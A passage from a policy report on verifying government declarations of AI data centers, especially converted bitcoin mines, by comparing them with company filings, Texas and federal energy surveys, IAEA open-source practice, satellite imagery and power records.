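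According to Blockworks' *Texas Blockchain Council says it has a ‘strong legal case’*, the EIA wanted to track miners' electricity demand, find the areas where it was growing fastest and measure where the power came from. Monthly records of each company's power use would have helped spot conversions. They would have revealed Ionic's falling electricity use within weeks, whereas it became public only when the company prepared to list.

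Riot Platforms and the Texas Blockchain Council, an industry group, sued on 22 February. They complained that the survey demanded "confidential, sensitive and proprietary information" and that EIA had no emergency to justify skipping public comment. EIA had cited a rising bitcoin price and a cold snap straining the grid, but the plaintiffs replied that miners are among the first customers to switch off in a cold snap. On 23 February, a federal judge blocked the survey and ordered EIA to sequester the answers it already had. In a settlement on 1 March, EIA agreed to destroy those answers and take public comment before trying again.

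EIA therefore received some answers, but nobody can now compare them with company filings. Several large miners were publishing their sites' capacity at the time, so a comparison would have shown how close those figures came to actual use. Riot told investors the size of its Texas mines while fighting the government's request in court. Its objection was partly to the procedure, but the case suggests that a company may resist giving a government regular operating data even when it advertises its capacity to shareholders.

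EIA's later work on data centers has gone more slowly. In an earlier pilot, it approached 50 facilities and received nine responses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption*. In March 2026, EIA (2026) announced three new pilots, also voluntary, that would ask 196 companies about only one site each. Its administrator wrote that the agency planned a mandatory survey afterwards, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

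On 27 November, EIA published its proposal to survey every US data center with at least 1 MW of computing capacity once a year, starting in 2027. It expects about 1,400 responses. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the notice does not state whether companies would have to answer. Comments are open until 26 January 2027.

EIA would collect the answers under a 2018 law that protects statistical data, so outsiders would see only totals. The law generally lets agencies use such answers only for statistics unless the respondent agrees otherwise, so even the US government probably couldn't copy them into a declaration of individual sites. This confidentiality encourages companies to respond, but it also makes the survey nearly useless for checking whether a particular site exists.

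A register of large loads that utilities fill in may turn out to be a better source than filings or surveys, because its figures would not come from the site's landlord. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese article that relies on a legal news service, reports that federal regulators have approved a rule requiring utilities to enter customers of 50 MW or more in such a register, including in PJM, the largest US grid region. It also reports that Congress passed a bill on 1 December that tells EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, its existing survey of the power industry. Both accounts are second-hand, so the rule and the bill would need checking.

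### What Texas collects

A 2023 Texas law requires bitcoin mines with a load above 75 MW on the state's main grid to register with the Public Utility Commission, which adopted detailed rules in late 2024. Owners report each mine's location, ownership and electricity demand.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of this register with company filings, though it would be fairly easy to design. A researcher could list every Texas mine above 75 MW that appears in filings, such as Riot's Rockdale and Corsicana sites, and count how many are on the register. The registered mines that no filing mentions would give a rough measure of what filings miss. Cedarvale would be a useful test because it was mining at well above 75 MW when Ionic was not yet listed on a stock exchange. Because the duty to register applies to mining, a large site's departure from the register may be a sign of conversion,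 although a mine that closed would also leave it.

The state's audit of data centers requires far more information. In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott paused approvals for large new data centers until officials had examined the projects. ERCOT, the grid operator, then surveyed 461 of them. KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026) reported that 247 had requested at least 75 MW and the other 214 between 25 and 75 MW. The questionnaire had more than 250 questions, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (2026). It covered ownership and controlling interests, power, water and tax breaks, and respondents had to attest that their answers were accurate. ERCOT separately asked 231 large power users for evidence that they were ready to build, such as a lease, deed or permits.

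About 95% of the projects responded to the audit. Fewer than a third of companies had answered an earlier state survey of data centers' water use, according to *Most data centers ignore Texas surveys about their water use* (Martinez, 2026). The pause is the most likely reason for the difference, since a developer that ignored the audit could expect to wait longer for its grid connection.

ERCOT had promised to keep individual answers confidential. It later asked the developers for permission to publish them, but only six projects had agreed by 3 December, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). An ERCOT executive thought some developers were worried about revealing exact locations and offered to publish the county instead of the coordinates. The state will not publish a list of the projects that refuse. So Texas officials will know who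 owns or controls almost every large project in the audit, but outsiders may have to keep relying on filings, permits and news reports.

### How nuclear inspectors use open sources

For decades the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has carried out inspections and checked states' nuclear declarations against published research, trade data and news reports. Wasil and colleagues note that the agency also uses satellite images to evaluate what states tell it and to plan inspections.

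In a well-documented example from 2004, IAEA staff noticed that present and former employees of Egypt's Atomic Energy Authority had published scientific papers that pointed to nuclear work the government had not reported. When the agency asked about the papers, Egypt gave inspectors access and acknowledged that it had failed to report some nuclear material and experiments. In a February 2005 report to its board, the agency called the failures a matter of concern but did not accuse Egypt of seeking a weapon, and it found that what inspectors had seen so far was consistent with Egypt's account of its activities.

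The scientists published as part of their careers, much as miners announce leases because investors like them. Both groups publish for their own reasons, which creates a record that the government did not write. The papers did not prove that Egypt had a weapons program or had even committed a serious violation, but they were specific enough that Egypt had to explain them.

The comparison with AI is weaker at the next step. IAEA inspectors can count and weigh nuclear material and take samples that reveal past work with uranium or plutonium. An inspector at a data center can count chips but cannot tell by looking around what the tenant trained there last month. The IAEA also had a legal agreement that let it demand an answer from Egypt, and no such agreement exists for AI sites.

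### Four possible results

If a state has declared its AI sites and an outsider has compiled a list from company filings, each site falls into one of four groups.

| | In company filings | Not in company filings |
|---|---|---|
| **Declared** | The site very probably exists. Its size and use may still be wrong | The state has disclosed something that filings would not have revealed |
| **Not declared** | Strong grounds for a question, with several innocent explanations | Invisible to this check, whether the state is hiding the site or there is nothing to hide |

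Agreement between a state's declaration and company filings may add little, because a government would probably compile its declaration by asking data center owners, the same companies that write the filings. If TeraWulf reported 102 MW at Lake Mariner to both the SEC and a government office, the match would show only that the company had been consistent. An error or lie in its records would appear in both places. Agreement is stronger evidence when the second record comes from someone else, such as the utility that reads the site's meter or the tenant that pays the rent. Even the two filings that pointed to Vega are not independent in this way, because Hut 8 and American Bitcoin share executives.

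Declared sites that filings do not mention are modest evidence that the declaration is honest, because the government could have left them out without being caught by this method. If it lists several privately owned former mines, it has also given up some of the easiest places to hide AI data centers. The evidence is only modest because a cheating government might declare a few unimportant private sites to appear honest.

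The most useful result for an inspector is a site that a company has disclosed and the government has not. The inspector can ask about a named building, citing a document and a date, and an honest government can usually resolve the question by allowing a visit or providing a utility bill. But the omission can have many innocent explanations. The site may be below the size limit. The company may have signed its lease after the declaration's cut-off date, or announced halls that it never built. The government may have listed the site under another company's name, as could easily happen with Lake Mariner's chain of owners and landlords.

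Many apparent omissions would come from how the agreement defines an AI site. If the United States had to declare its running AI sites on 31 December 2026, it should list Denton, Lake Mariner and Cedarvale. It could leave out Corsicana, which Riot does not expect to start handing over until September 2027, and Dowagiac, unless its first halls opened in December after all. If the agreement also covered sites with signed contracts, both would belong on the list. An inspector who did not know which rule applied could mistake the two omissions for breaches.

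When neither list contains a site, the comparison gives no information. That is where a government would put anything it was determined to hide.

### A hypothetical count

In a hypothetical example with illustrative numbers, a country has 100 converted mining sites. Listed companies run 70 of them, and their filings reveal 63. The other seven go undetected because, for instance, the contract was not material or the company did not name the site. Unlisted operators run the remaining 30, which no filing mentions.

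The government declares 90 sites and omits ten. If it picked the ten at random, filings would expose 6.3 of them on average, because 63 of the 100 sites are in filings. If it picked all ten from the 30 unlisted sites, filings would expose none.

| Sites omitted | Average number exposed if chosen at random | Chance of exposing at least one if chosen at random | Exposed if all are unlisted |
|---|---|---|---|
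| 1 | 0.6 | 63% | 0 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 95% | 0 |
| 10 | 6.3 | More than 99.9% | 0 |

Filings are therefore very good at catching accidental omissions. If a government forgot three sites or its officials lost some forms, the filings would almost certainly reveal at least one of the missing sites. But they can't catch deliberate omissions by a government that reads them first. It could omit up to 37 sites, the 30 unlisted ones and the seven that listed companies did not reveal, and still match the filings perfectly.

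A standard statistical method fails for the same reason. Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching two samples, multiplying their sizes and dividing by the number of fish that appear in both. If the ten omissions were random, the declaration would have 90 sites, the filings 63 and the overlap would be about 56.7, which gives an estimate of 100, the true number. If the government omitted only unlisted sites, the overlap would be all 63 and the estimate would be 90, exactly matching the false declaration. This happens because the method assumes that the two lists miss sites independently.

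The result also depends heavily on the share of conversions that listed companies run. If they ran only 30 of the 100, roughly US-listed miners' share of bitcoin's computing power, and filings revealed 27, the filings would expose at least one of three random omissions 62% of the time instead of 95%. Mining share is only a loose guide to conversions, though, and listed miners have announced many of the known ones. The calculation also counts all sites equally, but one hidden site the size of Corsicana matters more than ten the size of Dowagiac, so an inspector would want to repeat it in megawatts.

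### How governments and companies could respond

A government is not quite as free to choose which sites to hide as the example suggests. It has to plan any concealment early, since most large conversions become public when the company signs a lease, long before any AI computers run. A filing that describes a site stays on EDGAR even if the site's owner later goes private. To hide Cedarvale, which Ionic described in its 2024 filing, the government would have to explain what had happened to a 240 MW mine.

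The check works best on the United States, where many converting miners are publicly listed. It works much less well on countries whose operators are private or state-owned, or file under lighter rules. For example, GDS and VNET, two Chinese data center companies listed on Nasdaq, use the looser Form 6-K. American negotiators might reasonably object that the method would expose omissions in their own country's declaration first.

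Classified work is a more definite gap. SEC Rule 0-6 bars companies from including classified information in the reports they file. A company that omits something for this reason must file a statement from the responsible US agency that the information is classified or that a decision on its classification is pending, so the omission can leave a trace. But the rule doesn't reveal contracts that the company did not have to file in the first place, and large defense contractors commonly report their classified business only as a total. Section 13(b)(3) of the Securities Exchange Act also allows the head of an agency to release a company from certain record-keeping duties in matters of national security.

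The exemption covers information that an agency has classified, so it would not normally apply to a commercial lease with an AI company. More likely, a site's lease and size would be public but its use secret, so filings would still show the building. Chinese rules in force since 2023 require companies listed abroad to get official approval before they disclose state secrets, so a Chinese company might also leave information out of a US filing because of secrecy, without saying that it had done so.

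Companies may disclose less once they know that foreign governments are reading. Much of the information that made the earlier cases traceable was voluntary, and Hut 8 has shown how much a miner can announce without naming the site. The refusal of some Texas developers to publish their answers suggests that companies withhold information when disclosure brings them no benefit. But miners raise most of their money from investors and lenders, who want to know where a project is and who will pay for it. For most companies, that pressure will probably outweigh a distant worry about arms control. Disclosure would fall most among companies that have military customers or enough cash to build without new investors, which are the ones an inspector would most want to see.

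The last objection is that many announced projects are never built, so a list drawn from filings will contain sites that do not exist. Grid operators have the same problem on a much larger scale. By late July 2026, large customers in Texas had requested 474 gigawatts, more than five times the highest demand the grid has ever met. ERCOT accepted 362 projects for its first joint study and excluded 373. *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that the US Energy Department has asked for a way to track whether each large project enters service or is delayed, reduced or cancelled. A signed lease is much better evidence than a request for power, but as Dowagiac shows, it does not guarantee a working data center.

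An inspector could greatly reduce the number of false alarms by recording the stage each site has reached. If a site has a lease but no financing, the inspector would note it in the file. If the owner reports rent from AI halls and the government has not declared the site, the inspector would ask about it immediately. This makes the check slower, since most conversions would not reach the rent stage until a year or so after the lease.

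### What images, permits and power records add

Satellite images can show whether a company has built what it announced. Epoch AI, a research group, combines them with permits and company statements in a public database of the largest AI data centers. It estimates a building's power from the cooling equipment visible in the images, since nearly all the electricity that enters a data center leaves as heat. Permits for generators and turbines can give a second estimate. Images are particularly useful after a lease is signed and before rent begins, when Form 8-K doesn't require progress reports. In the autumn of 2025, when Core Scientific was holding no earnings calls, images could have shown whether the halls at Denton had roofs and cooling units.

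Such a database relies partly on company announcements, so it is not a fully independent second list. If Epoch AI's researchers learn a site's planned capacity from a press release, a match with the company's 10-Q adds no evidence. Their counts of cooling units and their permit figures do add evidence, because they come from what a construction crew built or what a state environmental agency issued.

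Satellite images are better for confirming sites than for finding them. A Harvard-led study published in November 2026 used satellite images and maps of building outlines to confirm 403 large data centers from a list of 675 possible ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *403 hyperscale US data centers used staggering 82 Terawatts of electricity*. The researchers needed that list, which came from the commercial data vendor Baxtel, to know where to look. Filings could provide a similar starting list for conversions, with the advantage that they give a date and a size.

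The study's electricity figures are much weaker evidence about any one site. The researchers multiplied each site's maximum capacity by the hours in a year and by an assumed level of use. Their total of 82 terawatt-hours, for 403 sites averaging 39.9 MW, implies average use of about 58% of capacity. This calculation cannot show whether a particular hall is empty or whether an owner has added one. To find that out, an inspector would need meter readings, which utilities seldom publish by customer. Power that a site generates for itself may not appear in grid data.

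Converted mines are especially hard to detect from power and heat data. Wasil and colleagues expect unusual power use to reveal hidden data centers, and infrared images to help find them because computers give off heat that is hard to conceal. But a mine already draws hundreds of megawatts and gives off the resulting heat. If its owner replaced the mining machines with AI computers, both might hardly change, and the government could go on describing the site as a mine.

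The pattern of a site's power use over time is better evidence of conversion than its total use, because miners often shut down when power is expensive and AI tenants seldom want to. A site that used to shut down on hot Texas afternoons but no longer does may have switched from mining to AI, or it may just have a new power contract.

An inspector could also test mining directly. Baker and colleagues give mining as the leading example of a computation whose results a verifier can check quickly and with near-certainty. Mining pools, which combine miners' machines and share the income, already check results this way to decide what to pay each member. An inspector could set the same kind of task to measure how much computing power a supposed mine has. Vega was designed to produce about 14.9 EH/s from 205 MW. If a site with similar machines and the same power use produced only half as much, mining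 would not account for about 100 MW. The inspector would still have to be in the building, because the answers could otherwise come from machines at a different mine.
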